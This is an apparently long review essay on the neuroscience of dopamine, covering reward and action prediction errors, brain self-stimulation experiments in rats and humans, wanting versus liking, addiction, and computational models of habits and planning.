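Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, reviewed recordings from single dopamine neurons in awake monkeys. In one task, a small light came on and the monkey had to touch a lever to get a drop of fruit juice. Early in training, most of the neurons fired a short burst just after the juice. After several days, the monkey reached for the lever as soon as it saw the light, and the neurons fired a burst after the light but did not respond to the juice. If the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the neurons' firing dropped below its normal rate at the moment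 when the juice should have come, more than a second after the light. No outside event marked that moment, so the brain must have predicted both that the juice would come and when.

The simple prediction error, reward received minus reward expected, explains the first burst and the dip, but not why the burst moves to the light. For that, Schultz and colleagues used a version that compares predictions from one moment to the next:

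δ(t) = r(t) + γV(t+1) − V(t)

Here r(t) is the reward at time t, V(t) is the prediction at time t of all the reward still to come, and γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose the juice is a reward of 1 and, for simplicity, γ is also 1. When the light comes on, the trained monkey's prediction jumps from 0 to 1, so the error is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1. When the juice arrives, there is no more to come, so the error is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. If the juice doesn't arrive, the error is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1. The light keeps producing an error however well the monkey knows the task, because the monkey can't predict when the light will come on.

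Recordings can't show that the burst causes learning, but later experiments that used light to control dopamine neurons could. They relied on *blocking*, an effect in which an animal learns little about a new cue if another cue already predicts the reward. If a rat already knows that a light predicts food, and a sound then always comes with the light, the rat learns almost nothing about the sound because the food is no surprise. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) describes a 2013 experiment by Steinberg and colleagues in which activating dopamine neurons was enough to make rats learn about a cue they would otherwise have ignored. Silencing dopamine neurons had the same effect as a negative error.

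The monkeys' dopamine neurons responded similarly to a morsel of apple and a drop of juice. Schultz and colleagues point out that an animal that learned only from such a signal might approach food when it was thirsty. They suggest that other parts of the brain keep track of what the reward is. Rats must have this kind of information to choose between a lever and a chain after filling up on pellets.

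### Whether an animal could be trying to maximise the error

Juice stops producing dopamine activity once a monkey expects it, which would be odd if animals worked to get that activity. In the earlier example, a rat moves its prediction one fifth of the way towards each new result. The errors from its first ten pellets add up to about 4.5, and their total can never exceed 5. A rat that pressed the lever for these errors would soon have almost nothing left to gain, and should look for a food it couldn't predict. Real rats keep pressing, and not always out of habit, since some of Bouton's rats were still goal-directed after long training.

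This argument has a weakness. If a trained monkey didn't touch the lever, it would get no juice and its dopamine neurons would briefly fire less, so a monkey that wanted to keep its dopamine activity up would touch the lever anyway. For any single choice, the action with the highest reward prediction error is also the one with the best expected result. Pursuing reward and pursuing dopamine activity would differ only over a longer period, because the dips in firing also wear off as the monkey stops expecting juice. After enough trials without any, its neurons would stay at their normal rate, and a monkey that cared only about prediction errors would lose nothing more by going without juice.

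A defender of the reward-as-goal hypothesis can reply that the animal could be maximising r, the reward from which the brain computes the error, rather than the error itself. Unlike the error, r doesn't shrink with experience, because the hundredth pellet counts as 1 just as the first did. This reply fits the theory well, since V is a prediction of future r, and Schultz and colleagues describe the error as a signal that may help the brain choose actions that maximise reward.

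But anyone who gives this reply abandons the idea that the dopamine error is itself the goal, and still has to say what r is in the brain, which the equations don't specify. "Maximise" is also ambiguous. A learner that follows prediction errors will end up doing whatever brings more r, whether or not it represents or wants r.

### Dopamine that strengthens repetition

Dopamine neurons that connect to the tail of the striatum, its rearmost part, hardly respond to reward but respond strongly when an animal moves. *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* (Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this response is an *action prediction error*, the difference between the action an animal takes and how strongly its brain predicted that action. This error does not depend on how good the result is. When a mouse goes left after a certain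 sound, the error is large if it has gone left after that sound only half the time, and small if it has nearly always done so.

Thirsty mice poked their noses into a central port and heard a rapid series of overlapping tones. They then had to choose the left or right port, depending on whether the tones were mostly low or high. The experimenters used a fluorescent sensor to measure dopamine in the tail of the striatum in ten mice and in the ventral striatum in seven. Ventral dopamine rose after a reward and dipped when there was none. In the tail, dopamine rose when the mouse turned toward the side opposite the sensor, and reward had little effect. The sounds had no significant effect when the mice heard them in an open arena they were exploring.

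The two signals changed in opposite directions. The table gives effect sizes as Cohen's d, the size of a difference in standard deviations:

| Change | Tail of striatum, at the movement | Ventral striatum, at the sound |
|---|---|---|
| Mice learned the task | Fell (1.19) | Rose (1.25) |
| Mice repeated their last choice for the same sound | Fell (1.72) | Rose (2.23) |
| White noise replaced a familiar sound | Rose (1.81) | Fell (1.04) |

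These changes are expected if the tail signals action prediction errors and the ventral striatum signals reward prediction errors. White noise, for example, gave the mouse no basis for predicting its own movement or a reward. Changes in the mice's speed and turning did not explain the fall in the tail's signal during learning. Rewards that were larger or smaller than expected had no significant effect on that signal.

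To test whether the tail signal drives learning, the experimenters used light to release dopamine in the tail on one side of the brain as mice made their choice, on trials where the sound favoured the opposite side. Over a session, the mice became more likely to choose that opposite side (d = 1.46 in ten mice with weaker light, and 2.07 in seven with stronger light). The light didn't affect the mouse's current choice, so it seems to have changed what the mouse learned. Releasing dopamine in the ventral striatum at the same moment had no significant effect (d = 0.19 or less), nor did releasing it in the tail when the mouse found out the result.

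Mice without the dopamine neurons that supply the tail of the striatum learned more slowly than normal mice (d = 1.71) and never became as accurate (d = 2.39). But action prediction errors can't teach the task alone, because a mouse that begins by guessing and repeats its past choices will go on guessing. In Greenstreet and colleagues' model, reward prediction errors first lead the mouse to favour the correct choice, and action prediction errors then strengthen that choice because the mouse keeps making it. As the model predicts, silencing neurons in the tail did not significantly affect choices early in training, but had a consistent effect once the mice were right more than about 65 per cent of the time.

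Greenstreet and colleagues propose that this is how habits form. If they are right, Thorndike's law needs amending, because satisfaction would decide which response an animal starts to repeat, and repetition would then strengthen it. The response should survive devaluation, since its strength wouldn't depend on the value of the outcome. A devaluation test in these mice would be a good check. Dopamine in the tail may also signal threat. Other laboratories found that it responds to threats such as air puffs and loud noises, and Greenstreet and colleagues saw this too, in the same mice. They suggest that separate groups of dopamine neurons may carry the two signals.

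An action prediction error follows an action rather than an outcome, so it isn't a reward signal in the usual sense. The terms "dopamine" and "the reward signal" are therefore not interchangeable, even when dopamine drives the animal's learning about what to do.

### Errors about cues that carry no value

Dopamine in the ventral striatum also responds to surprises unrelated to reward. In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) used a procedure called *sensory preconditioning*. Hungry rats first experienced cue A followed by cue B, and cue C followed by cue D, without any food. Food pellets then followed B, and nothing followed D. Finally, the experimenters presented the cues without food. Normal rats spent more time at the food port during A than during C, although food had never followed either cue, so they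 must have learned that A leads to B before B was paired with food.

Costa and colleagues measured dopamine in the nucleus accumbens and the dorsomedial striatum of 14 rats. At first, all four cues produced a similar peak. The peaks shrank over 12 trials, possibly because the cues were no longer new. Kutlu, Zachry and colleagues had already found that new, neutral cues release dopamine in mice and that the response fades with repetition (*Dopamine signaling in the nucleus accumbens core mediates latent inhibition*, 2022). But in the rats, the response to the predictable cues, B and D, shrank faster and further than the response to A and C. The difference was large in the accumbens (F = 20.1, p = 0.0006, partial eta squared of about 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1) and smaller in the dorsomedial striatum (F = 9.6, p = 0.004, partial eta squared of about 0.26).

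Two further experiments tested whether prediction was responsible. In five other rats, the experimenters reversed the order of each pair after training. B and D now came without warning, and the dopamine response to them returned on the first reversed trial (F = 15.1, p = 0.018, for the effect of predictability). In six more rats, the experimenters swapped the second cues, so that A led to D and C led to B. B and D were familiar and still followed another cue, but the dopamine response to them increased (F = 18.0, p = 0.008, for the change after the swap). It came later than usual, one to three seconds after the cue began, perhaps because the rats needed time to recognise the unexpected cue. These groups are small, but the pattern during training was the same in all three.

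When B later began to predict food, the same recording sites showed ordinary reward prediction errors, so one signal seems to carry both kinds of error. In the last stage, rats visited the food port more for A than for C, but their dopamine responses to A and C were about equal. An earlier study, by contrast, had found that dopamine neurons fired more for A.

The cues may have had some value, because information is useful or because the rats had come to associate sounds in general with food. Costa and colleagues reply that animals won't work to obtain cues trained this way, and that the response to A and C should have grown during training if the cues were rewarding. Salience, the idea that dopamine marks whatever deserves attention, is harder to rule out. Unexpected cues deserve more attention, so a broad enough notion of salience predicts the same results.

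Other experiments show that dopamine signals affect learning. In earlier studies of sensory preconditioning, activating or silencing dopamine neurons changed whether rats learned that one neutral cue led to another. In *Dopamine errors drive excitatory and inhibitory components of backward conditioning*, Seitz, Hoang and colleagues (2022) presented a cue after a reward instead of before it. When they silenced dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area between the reward and the cue, the animals did not learn how the two were related. Based on these results, they described dopamine as a general teaching signal rather than a signal of value.

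### The dispute over the prediction-error account

According to Dudhabhate and Costa, the pattern in the monkeys' neurons is among the most replicated findings in neuroscience. Researchers agree much less about what it means. Costa's results extend the idea of a prediction error beyond reward. Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, reject the idea and argue that dopamine only sometimes resembles a prediction error.

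A prediction-error learner starts with the cue and learns how much reward follows it. In Jeong and colleagues' proposal, the animal starts with the reward and looks back in memory for whatever came before it more often than chance. Dopamine marks an event as one whose cause is worth learning. The animal then turns this backward association into a prediction using Bayes' rule:

P(reward after cue) = P(cue before reward) × P(reward) / P(cue)

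Suppose a cue comes 100 times and a reward comes 10 times, always after the cue. The probability that the cue preceded a given reward (the backward association) is 1, but the predicted probability that a reward will follow the cue is 1 × 10/100, or 0.1.

This proposal also accounts for the classic results, including blocking, so Jeong and colleagues designed 11 tests for which the two theories make different predictions. They measured dopamine in the accumbens of mice. Among the results were these:

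- Mice that had never tasted sucrose got drops of it at random moments, 12 seconds apart on average. The prediction error should have been largest at first and then shrunk slightly. Instead, the dopamine response grew in every mouse, although the mice had licked eagerly from the first drop.
- The mice learned that sucrose came three seconds after a cue, and the experimenters then lengthened the delay to nine seconds. A more distant reward should make the cue less valuable, but the dopamine response to it did not change significantly.
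- When sucrose stopped coming, the mice stopped licking after the cue, but it still released dopamine.
- A cue sometimes came again before the sucrose from the previous cue had arrived. On the standard model, the mouse treats the new cue as a sign that it has missed a reward, so dopamine should dip. The response was weaker than usual but still positive.

If the dopamine response to an unannounced reward grows with experience, as in the first result, an animal that wanted dopamine would have a lasting reason to seek that reward. The argument from shrinking errors about what animals could be maximising would then apply only to rewards that the animal can predict.

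Defenders of prediction errors usually answer such results by changing their assumptions about what the animal knows. For example, the standard theory doesn't predict that dopamine will climb steadily as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects, but it can explain the climb if value rises more and more steeply near the goal. Any such explanation must also account for a result from Floeder, Jeong and colleagues (2025), who found in *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales* that these ramps appear only when the gap between trials is short compared with the trial. Defenders also suggest that when rewards stop, the animal infers that it is in a new situation and keeps its old predictions for the old one, which would explain how a memory survives extinction.

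In the preprint *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues (2026) tested this second answer. Mice learned that two tones, A and B, each led to sucrose half the time. Some mice then heard A without sucrose until they stopped responding to it. When A began to predict sucrose again, they relearned it within a few trials. Other mice had the same sessions without sucrose, followed by days on which they heard only B, which still led to sucrose. These mice were slow to relearn A, though their memory of it should have been safe if the sessions without sucrose had made them infer a new situation. On the backward-looking account, every reward that came without A weakened the memory that A comes before rewards.

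In a related version of the experiment, the experimenters mixed unrewarded A trials with rewarded B trials, which also made mice slow to relearn A. When they silenced dopamine neurons for five seconds after each reward, the mice relearned A quickly. So dopamine activity after the reward on B trials affected what the mice remembered about A, even though A was absent from those trials.

The standard theory also has difficulty explaining how the time between rewards affects learning. In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) gave mice the same pairings of a tone and sucrose, either about one minute or about ten minutes apart. The first group needed 94 pairings to learn and the second only 8.8, so both took about the same total time. Dopamine responses to the tone appeared after 36 pairings in the first group and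 3.6 in the second. A prediction-error learner could match this if it learned more from each error when rewards were further apart, but the standard theory gives no reason why it should. The backward-looking theory does, because it holds that animals learn each time a reward arrives, and learn more from each reward when rewards are rarer.

Most of this evidence for backward learning comes from one research group, and the memory experiments are very recent. Dudhabhate and Costa expect the prediction-error theory to be either greatly improved or abandoned. Dopamine neurons also differ in their connections and activity. Reward prediction errors are clearest in the neurons that run from the ventral tegmental area to the ventral striatum, so a theory that fits these neurons may not explain dopamine elsewhere.

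### Teaching and wanting

In each of these theories, dopamine changes what an animal learns, but the theories leave open whether the animal wants dopamine. Three monkeys might touch the lever when the light comes on for different reasons: one wants juice, one wants the burst of dopamine activity, and one acts out of habit. All three could have learned to expect juice after the light, so an electrode could record the same burst at the light and the same dip when no juice came.

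Greenstreet and colleagues found that mice neither sought out nor avoided a place where light released dopamine in the tail of the striatum, although the same kind of stimulation changed their choices in the sound task, so that signal can teach a mouse without attracting it. When mice could choose freely between ports, they favoured the port where stimulation released dopamine in the ventral striatum. But this preference could be a trained response, so it doesn't show that the mice wanted the dopamine.

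## Animals and people able to stimulate the reward system directly

Since the 1950s, experimenters have been able to give a rat a lever that activates part of its brain and delivers nothing else. If the rat presses the lever to get that activity, it is pursuing a signal without the food or water that normally produces it. But the rat would also press if the signal only trained it to do so, so experimenters have to find out whether the rat knows what the lever does and wants that effect.

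### Rats with electrodes

James Olds, an American psychologist, discovered the effect by accident while giving a rat quarter-second bursts of current through an electrode in its brain. He noticed that the rat kept returning to the place where it had last received one (National Academy of Sciences, *James Olds*, 1999). In *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area*, Olds and Milner (1954) let rats deliver the current themselves. Four rats with electrodes in the septal area, towards the front of the brain, spent 75 to 92 per cent of the time responding when the current was on and 6 to 21 per cent when it was off, according to SimpleStudy's revision notes, *Olds & Milner (1954) Positive Reinforcement Produced by Electrical Stimulation*.

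Olds (1958) reported in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain* that when a pedal did nothing, rats stepped on it about 25 times in the first hour and no more than about five times an hour after that. When it delivered current to the brain, they stepped on it at least 200 times an hour. Some rats with electrodes in the rear of the hypothalamus reached about 5,000 times an hour, and one midbrain site produced rates of up to 7,000. The effect depended heavily on the electrode's location. Of 76 electrodes in an early survey, 36 made rats stimulate themselves, 11 made them avoid the current, and 29 did neither.

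Routtenberg and Lindy (1965), in *Effects of the availability of rewarding septal and hypothalamic stimulation*, let food-deprived rats press for brain stimulation as well as for food, and some chose stimulation over food they needed. Olds had already compared the two by making rats cross a floor that shocked their feet. Well-fed rats tolerated far more painful shocks to reach stimulation than rats that had gone 24 hours without food did to reach a meal. One of his rats pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and started again at the same rate. Others slowed down, including a rat with a septal electrode that pressed 1,000 times in a one-hour session but only about 1,000 times in total when it had a whole day.

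Animals that can stimulate their own reward system don't always give up everything else. Valenstein and Beer (1964), in *Continuous opportunity for reinforcing brain stimulation*, let one rat stimulate itself at any time for 20 days. It averaged 29.2 presses a minute, a total of about 840,000, and showed no sign of stopping. A rat can't live 20 days without water, so it must have paused to drink.

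Pressing this fast might be a loop in which each burst of current provokes the next press. To test this, Olds had hungry rats run through a maze to a pedal that delivered current. Their first run of the day took more than 100 seconds on day one, about 50 on day two, 30 on day three and 12 on day four. A loop can't explain this improvement, because each of these runs came before the rats had received any current that day. But the rats could have improved either because they knew that the maze led to stimulation or because the current had strengthened the correct turns.

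Switching off the current doesn't help much either. HedWeb's *James Olds* reproduces a popular account in which Olds describes a rat that pressed about every five seconds and soon stopped when the current was off. The rat may have realised that the lever no longer worked, but a model-free learner would stop quickly too. If it moves a stored value one fifth of the way towards each new result, ten presses without current, which take less than a minute at this rat's speed, reduce the value to about a tenth of its original level.

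It is also unclear what the stimulation resembled to the rats. At some sites, hungry rats pressed faster than full ones, and at others, castrated male rats pressed faster after a testosterone injection. In 16 rats, the sites where hunger increased pressing tended to be those where testosterone reduced it. Olds concluded that the brain has separate reward systems for food and sex. If so, some of his rats may have been pursuing something that resembled food to them, not a general reward signal.

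### Stimulating dopamine neurons with light

An electrode excites many kinds of cell around its tip. *Dopamine neurons do not constitute an obligatory stage* argues that the brain doesn't always need dopamine neurons to evaluate and pursue this kind of stimulation, so the early experiments can't show that rats work for dopamine. Experimenters can now add a light-sensitive protein to dopamine neurons alone and activate them with light from an optical fibre.

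In *Operant Self-Stimulation of Dopamine Neurons in the Substantia Nigra*, mice quickly learned to press a lever for five seconds of light that stimulated these neurons. When the experimenters swapped the working lever with one that did nothing, the three mice they tested changed their preference. The mice showed no sign of satiety. This makes it harder to test whether the stimulation is a goal, because experimenters can't devalue it as they can food, by letting the mouse have its fill.

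Model-free learning could explain why animals press so persistently for light. In the usual example, the value of pressing for pellets levels off at 1. But suppose light creates a prediction error of 1 however well the animal expects it. Each press then adds 0.2 to the stored value, which reaches 2 after ten presses and 20 after a hundred. The animal would press more and more without knowing what pressing produces. The real effect is probably less extreme, because there is evidence that expectation also reduces the dopamine release that stimulation causes.

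Pan Vazquez, Zimmerman and colleagues found that mice kept adjusting their choices to get light stimulation of dopamine neurons paired with a sound. Of the learning models they compared, a version of Q-learning, a model-free method, fit the choices best. The sound may also have influenced the mice, because in *Sensory Cues Potentiate VTA Dopamine Mediated Reinforcement*, rats made many more nose pokes for stimulation when a sensory cue came with it. Some apparent pursuit of dopamine may therefore be attraction to a cue.

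### Whether rats represent the stimulation as an outcome

Millard, Hoang and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive representations of intracranial self-stimulation of midbrain dopamine neurons*, tested whether rats think of the stimulation as a particular outcome, as they do with pellets. Dopamine neurons typically fire at 10 to 20 spikes a second for about half a second when something unexpected happens. Six rats received one-second trains of light at 20 pulses a second, close to the natural rate. Five received 50 pulses a second, typical of self-stimulation experiments.

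For ten days, the rats heard a clicker and white noise at different times. Sucrose pellets came during one sound and stimulation during the other, whatever the rats did. The experimenters then trained them for eight days, without the sounds, to press one lever for pellets and another for stimulation. At first every press earned a reward, then one press in five on average, then one in ten. In the final test, the rats heard the sounds and could press either lever, but neither lever delivered a reward.

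Psychologists call this a test of *Pavlovian-to-instrumental transfer*. The rats had never heard the sounds during lever training, so reinforcement could not have linked a sound directly to a lever. A rat that responds to the sound paired with stimulation by pressing the stimulation lever in particular must connect the two through the stimulation itself. If the sound has only become generally attractive, the rat should press both levers more.

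| | 20 pulses a second | 50 pulses a second |
|---|---|---|
| Pressing for stimulation when each reward took several presses | Weak | About as strong as for pellets |
| Effect of the stimulation sound | No reliable increase on either lever | Increase on the stimulation lever |
| Effect of the pellet sound | Increase on the pellet lever | Increase on the pellet lever |

Rats therefore represented the stimulation as a specific outcome at 50 pulses a second, but apparently not at 20. Millard and colleagues found the same result at 20 pulses in a new group of rats. The sound for stimulation did not increase pressing on both levers at either rate, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that dopamine gives cues a general value.

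The slower stimulation still affected learning. In a blocking experiment, nine other rats learned that a visual cue predicted a particular food. The experimenters then added a sound, which rats would normally ignore because the visual cue already predicted the food. When 20-pulse stimulation accompanied the food, the rats learned about the sound. After the experimenters devalued that food, the rats responded to the sound less, so they had learned to expect the food itself. The stimulation taught the rats about food without being worth much to them, as the training hypothesis predicts a natural dopamine signal would. The evidence is weak, though, since the main comparison only just reached significance (p = 0.047) on a one-tailed test.

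The 20-pulse stimulation still had some value to the rats. The same rats that wouldn't work hard for it poked their noses into a hole at a high rate when every poke earned it. They may have wanted it enough to make one poke for it, but not five or ten presses.

The slower stimulation may also have been a poor imitation of the natural signal. In recordings from seven neurons, both rates produced about the same number of spikes, but the faster rate produced more of them at the start of the second. In three rats, the faster rate released more dopamine in the nucleus accumbens. A food pellet released dopamine for longer than either rate did, and it released significantly more than 20 pulses a second but not significantly more than 50. So although 50 pulses a second is an unnatural rate for the neurons, the dopamine release it causes may be closer to what food produces. If release is what matters,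 the rats' lack of interest in the slower stimulation doesn't show that they would be indifferent to the full amount of dopamine released by a meal.

Even the 50-pulse result doesn't establish that stimulation was a goal in the full sense. The transfer test shows that the rats connected the lever with stimulation, but not that they wanted it. A sound that brings an outcome to mind can trigger the matching action even when the animal no longer wants the outcome, as happens with food after devaluation. To test whether stimulation was a goal, experimenters would have to make it unwanted, perhaps by pairing it with illness, and see whether the rats stopped pressing for it.

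### Wanting without liking

A rat that presses a lever 2,000 times an hour may do so because it enjoys the stimulation. But if "wanting" and "liking" are distinct, as Berridge proposes, the stimulation could make the lever attractive without giving any pleasure.

The main evidence that dopamine isn't needed for pleasure comes from rats that have lost nearly all their dopamine. Berridge and Robinson (1998), in *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, tested rats with losses of up to 99 per cent. They concluded that dopamine makes rewards "wanted" but is not responsible for the pleasure of a reward or for learning about that pleasure. Mice with unusually high dopamine levels are more motivated to get a sweet reward but show no more "liking" when they taste it. Experiments using light have since shown that dopamine activity drives some kinds of learning, so Berridge and Robinson's conclusion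 about learning looks too sweeping, though rats may not need dopamine for every kind.

However, some evidence suggests that blocking dopamine makes a sweet solution less pleasant to rats. *Dopamine, activation of ingestion and evaluation of response efficacy* reports that dopamine blockers shorten the bursts in which rats lick the solution, much as diluting the sugar does. But a rat has to approach a spout and choose to drink, so its licking also depends on motivation. *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger* therefore argues for putting the solution straight into the rat's mouth and scoring its facial reactions. The same objection applies to the licking speeds that Wassum and colleagues used to measure palatability when they blocked opioids.

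Warlow, Naffziger and Berridge (2020), in *The central amygdala recruits mesocorticolimbic circuitry for pursuit of reward or pain*, made rats pursue a painful object, an electrified metal rod in a box. Whenever a rat came within two centimetres of the rod, light activated neurons in the central nucleus of its amygdala. Control rats, in which the light had no effect, touched the rod once or twice and then stayed away, and many kicked bedding over it, as rats do with a threat. The stimulated rats averaged five shocks on the first day, seven on the second and eight on the third. They flinched at each shock as the control rats did, but soon came back, sniffed the rod and often chewed it. They also climbed over a barrier to reach it and poked their noses into a hole to hear a sound they associated with it.

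Only 7 of 29 rats worked for the amygdala stimulation when they could get it by touching a harmless metal spout, so wanting the stimulation itself probably doesn't explain why the rats put up with the shocks. The stimulation also didn't make them approach a rod that gave no shocks. If it simply reinforced whatever the rats were doing, it should have strengthened approach to either rod. Most rats quickly lost interest in the electrified rod when the experimenters stopped the stimulation, whereas a habit would be expected to persist. Warlow and colleagues conclude that the stimulation made the rod itself "wanted", although they can't rule out that it dulled the pain slightly in a few rats.

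Nguyen and Berridge (2025), in *Wanting what hurts*, found a similar attraction in more rats. Over the first three days, stimulated rats received about 14 shocks a day, against fewer than two for control rats. The number fell to two or three when the light was off and rose to about 11 when it came back on. However, about 60 per cent of these rats did work for the stimulation alone. The others were still strongly attracted to the rod, so wanting the stimulation can't be the whole explanation. It may still contribute, because the rats that worked for the stimulation touched the rod somewhat more, although the groups were too small to show whether that difference was real.

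These experiments separate motivation from pleasure and, to some extent, from pursuit of the reward signal itself. Activity in the brain's reward circuits can make an animal pursue a particular object without making it pursue that activity. However, the stimulation was in the amygdala. It also activated dopamine regions, but pressing a lever for dopamine stimulation may work differently.

### People with electrodes

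A few people have also been able to stimulate their own brains. Their cases are useful because they could describe what they felt, but the reports are weak evidence.

Robert Heath, a psychiatrist in New Orleans, began implanting electrodes in patients' brains in the 1950s. In *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man* (1963), he described two patients who could choose which of several sites to stimulate. A man with narcolepsy most often pressed the button for his septal area, which he said made him feel as if he were building up to an orgasm. A man with epilepsy found stimulation of some sites pleasant, but the button he pressed most often made him feel that he was about to recall a memory, and he said he kept pressing it because he couldn't quite recall it. If his explanation was accurate, he wasn't pressing simply for pleasure. In 1972, Heath and his colleague Charles Moan reported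 that a young man, whom they described as euphoric, had stimulated himself up to 1,500 times in a three-hour session and protested when they disconnected him.

Heath and Moan were trying to change this man's sexual orientation, which would be indefensible today, and as a psychiatric patient he may not have felt free to refuse. The research also has serious scientific problems, because the patients were few and ill, and most of what we know about their feelings comes from doctors who expected the stimulation to be pleasurable.

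Portenoy and colleagues described a better-documented case in *Compulsive Thalamic Self-Stimulation* (1986). Doctors had implanted an electrode in a woman's thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, to relieve chronic pain. She found that the current also produced erotic sensations. At the worst point she stimulated herself all day, neglected her hygiene and her family, and developed a sore on the finger she used to turn the dial. She also tampered with the device to increase the current. At times she begged her family to limit her access to it, then demanded it back.

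Her tampering is better evidence of a goal than pressing, however frequent, because a person with only a trained urge to turn a dial would have no reason to look for another way to increase the current. She may have wanted the sensations, relief from pain, or both. But at least some of the time, she also wanted to stop. If the stimulation had been her only ultimate goal, it is hard to see why she would have asked her family to keep it from her, unless she expected to feel better overall without it. We can't tell from one case how common this is, and the electrode was not in a dopamine region.

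### Addictive drugs

Far more people stimulate these circuits with drugs. Most addictive drugs increase brief bursts of dopamine activity in some way, and people go to great lengths to get them. Many users would say they take a drug for the feeling, which suggests that a pleasure or sensation can be a goal. But people also take drugs to relieve pain or withdrawal, and the feeling isn't always necessary. Berridge cites an experiment in which people addicted to cocaine worked for infusions of it, and chose them over salt water, at doses too low to produce any pleasure or arousal they could report. The effect may have been too faint for them to notice, or the drug may have trained the response without their wanting it.

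Berridge explains addiction as excessive "wanting", which can conflict with what a person consciously desires, so someone may feel drawn to a drug that they have decided to give up and don't expect to enjoy. Millard and colleagues suggest instead that people with addictions seek drugs to get a specific sensory experience, not because the cues and actions that lead to it have become valuable. This extrapolates a long way from five rats that received 50 pulses of light a second, and they suggest it only on the assumption that drugs act in a similar way.

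If a drug user's goal is the sensation, the user should lose interest after learning that the drug no longer produces it. On Berridge's account, the sight of the drug could still be attractive. The woman with the thalamic electrode fits parts of both accounts, since she sought more of a sensation and also wanted to be free of the device.

Animals don't always prefer a drug that raises dopamine to an ordinary reward. When Warlow and colleagues let rats choose between cocaine and sucrose, the five control rats chose each about equally. Rats given amygdala stimulation with one of the two rewards chose that reward 87 per cent of the time.

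### From stimulation to ordinary life

An animal can learn to work for brain activity that it could never produce before, but this doesn't show that it was pursuing that activity all along. Rats also learn to work for sucrose pellets, which wild rats don't eat, and that isn't evidence that wild rats eat seeds in order to get them. A rat has to receive stimulation at least once before it can aim at it, and the stimulation itself may create the goal.

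Olds noticed that after a single burst of current at the best sites, rats began to search the box eagerly. Stimulation that causes "wanting" would make a rat search whether or not it had wanted anything of the kind before, so the searching is not enough to show that the rats recognised something they had always wanted.

The rats that chose stimulation over food show that stimulation can be worth more than food, but not that food is only a means to the reward signal. If it were, a rat with plenty of stimulation should care less about eating, but often the reverse happens. At one site where a rat stimulated itself more than 1,000 times an hour, Olds found that the current increased eating by almost half. *Identical "feeding" and "rewarding" systems in the lateral hypothalamus of rats* (1962) reports that every animal that ate in response to stimulation also stimulated itself at a high rate.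 A defender of the reward-as-goal hypothesis could reply that an animal that never gets enough of the signal has reason to take whatever food adds to it. The current may also have activated hunger cells that happen to lie next to reward cells.

The fact that animals spend their lives looking for food, water and mates is also weak evidence that they don't pursue the signal. Outside the laboratory, the signal hardly ever comes without one of these things. A rat that cared only about the signal would still have to find food, and natural selection would do little to eliminate it as long as it ate, drank and bred like any other rat. This rat and one that cared about food, water and mates themselves would behave differently only when something separated the signal from its usual source, as electrodes and drugs do.

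## Computational models of habits, planning and bodily need

A computational model of behaviour specifies what an animal stores, how experience changes it, and how the animal uses it to choose. The model must also specify what reward does. Reward might only adjust stored numbers after an action, or it might help the animal compare the outcomes it expects. Some theorists also derive reward from the body's needs.

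### Two controllers and an arbiter

In 2005, Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan proposed that habits are model-free and goal-directed actions are model-based. In their theory, the brain estimates an action's value by both methods, and a process called *arbitration* determines which estimate controls behaviour.

Suppose a trained rat has a 90 per cent chance of getting a pellet when it presses a lever, and a pellet is worth 1. Model-free learning has left the rat with a stored value of 0.9 for pressing. A planner multiplies the chance of a pellet by its worth and also gets 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The experimenter then removes the lever and pairs pellets with illness until they are worth nothing to the rat. The stored value is still 0.9, because the rat hasn't pressed since. The planner now gets 0.9 × 0 = 0. When the lever returns, a rat under model-free control presses as before, while a planner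 has no reason to.

Daw, Niv and Dayan proposed that the brain relies on either model-free learning or planning, depending on which gives the less uncertain estimate. Model-free learning is unreliable at first because information about a reward spreads back through the stored values only gradually. Planning makes better use of limited experience, but errors in its calculations can build up with every step the animal looks ahead. Planning should therefore control behaviour early in training. With long practice, the stored values become accurate while the calculation errors remain, so habit takes over.

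This theory accounts for more than overtraining. An action close to the food needs only a short plan, so it should stay goal-directed for longer than an earlier action in the same sequence. Two actions for two foods give the animal more to learn, so its stored values should take longer to become reliable, which is consistent with the finding that rats with two levers stayed goal-directed through extensive training. The theory might also explain why Bouton's overtrained rats became goal-directed again in an unfamiliar box, where their stored values may be unreliable. But the rats' knowledge of what the lever produced also came from the old box, so the theory would have to explain why the move left that knowledge less uncertain than the stored values.

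A practical difficulty is that the brain may have to work out a plan to find out how uncertain the plan is, in which case relying on the habit saves little effort. In the model from *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals* (Zhang, van Wissen and colleagues, 2024), habit and goal values both feed into a single decision, in which support for each action builds up over time. When habit and goal conflict, the actions they favour compete within that decision, so the model needs no arbiter to choose between two controllers first.

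### The two-step task

Daw and colleagues introduced the two-step task in 2011 to measure how much people rely on each method. A person first chooses between two options, A and B. A usually leads to a second stage that we can call the blue room, and B usually leads to a different one, the green room. On about 30 per cent of trials, the choice leads to the other room instead. The person then makes a second choice, which may win money. The chances of winning change slowly, so the person has to keep learning.

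Trials with a rare transition distinguish model-free learning from planning. Suppose someone chooses A, lands unexpectedly in the green room and wins. A model-free learner that credits the win to its first choice becomes more likely to choose A again. A planner instead raises the value of the green room, which B usually leads to. If that value rises by 0.2, the planner's value for A rises by 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 and its value for B by 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14, which favours a switch to B.

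People's choices typically look like a mixture of the two patterns. Researchers fit a number between 0 and 1 to each person's choices to describe the mixture, and many have treated a mixture that leans model-free as a sign of strong habits.

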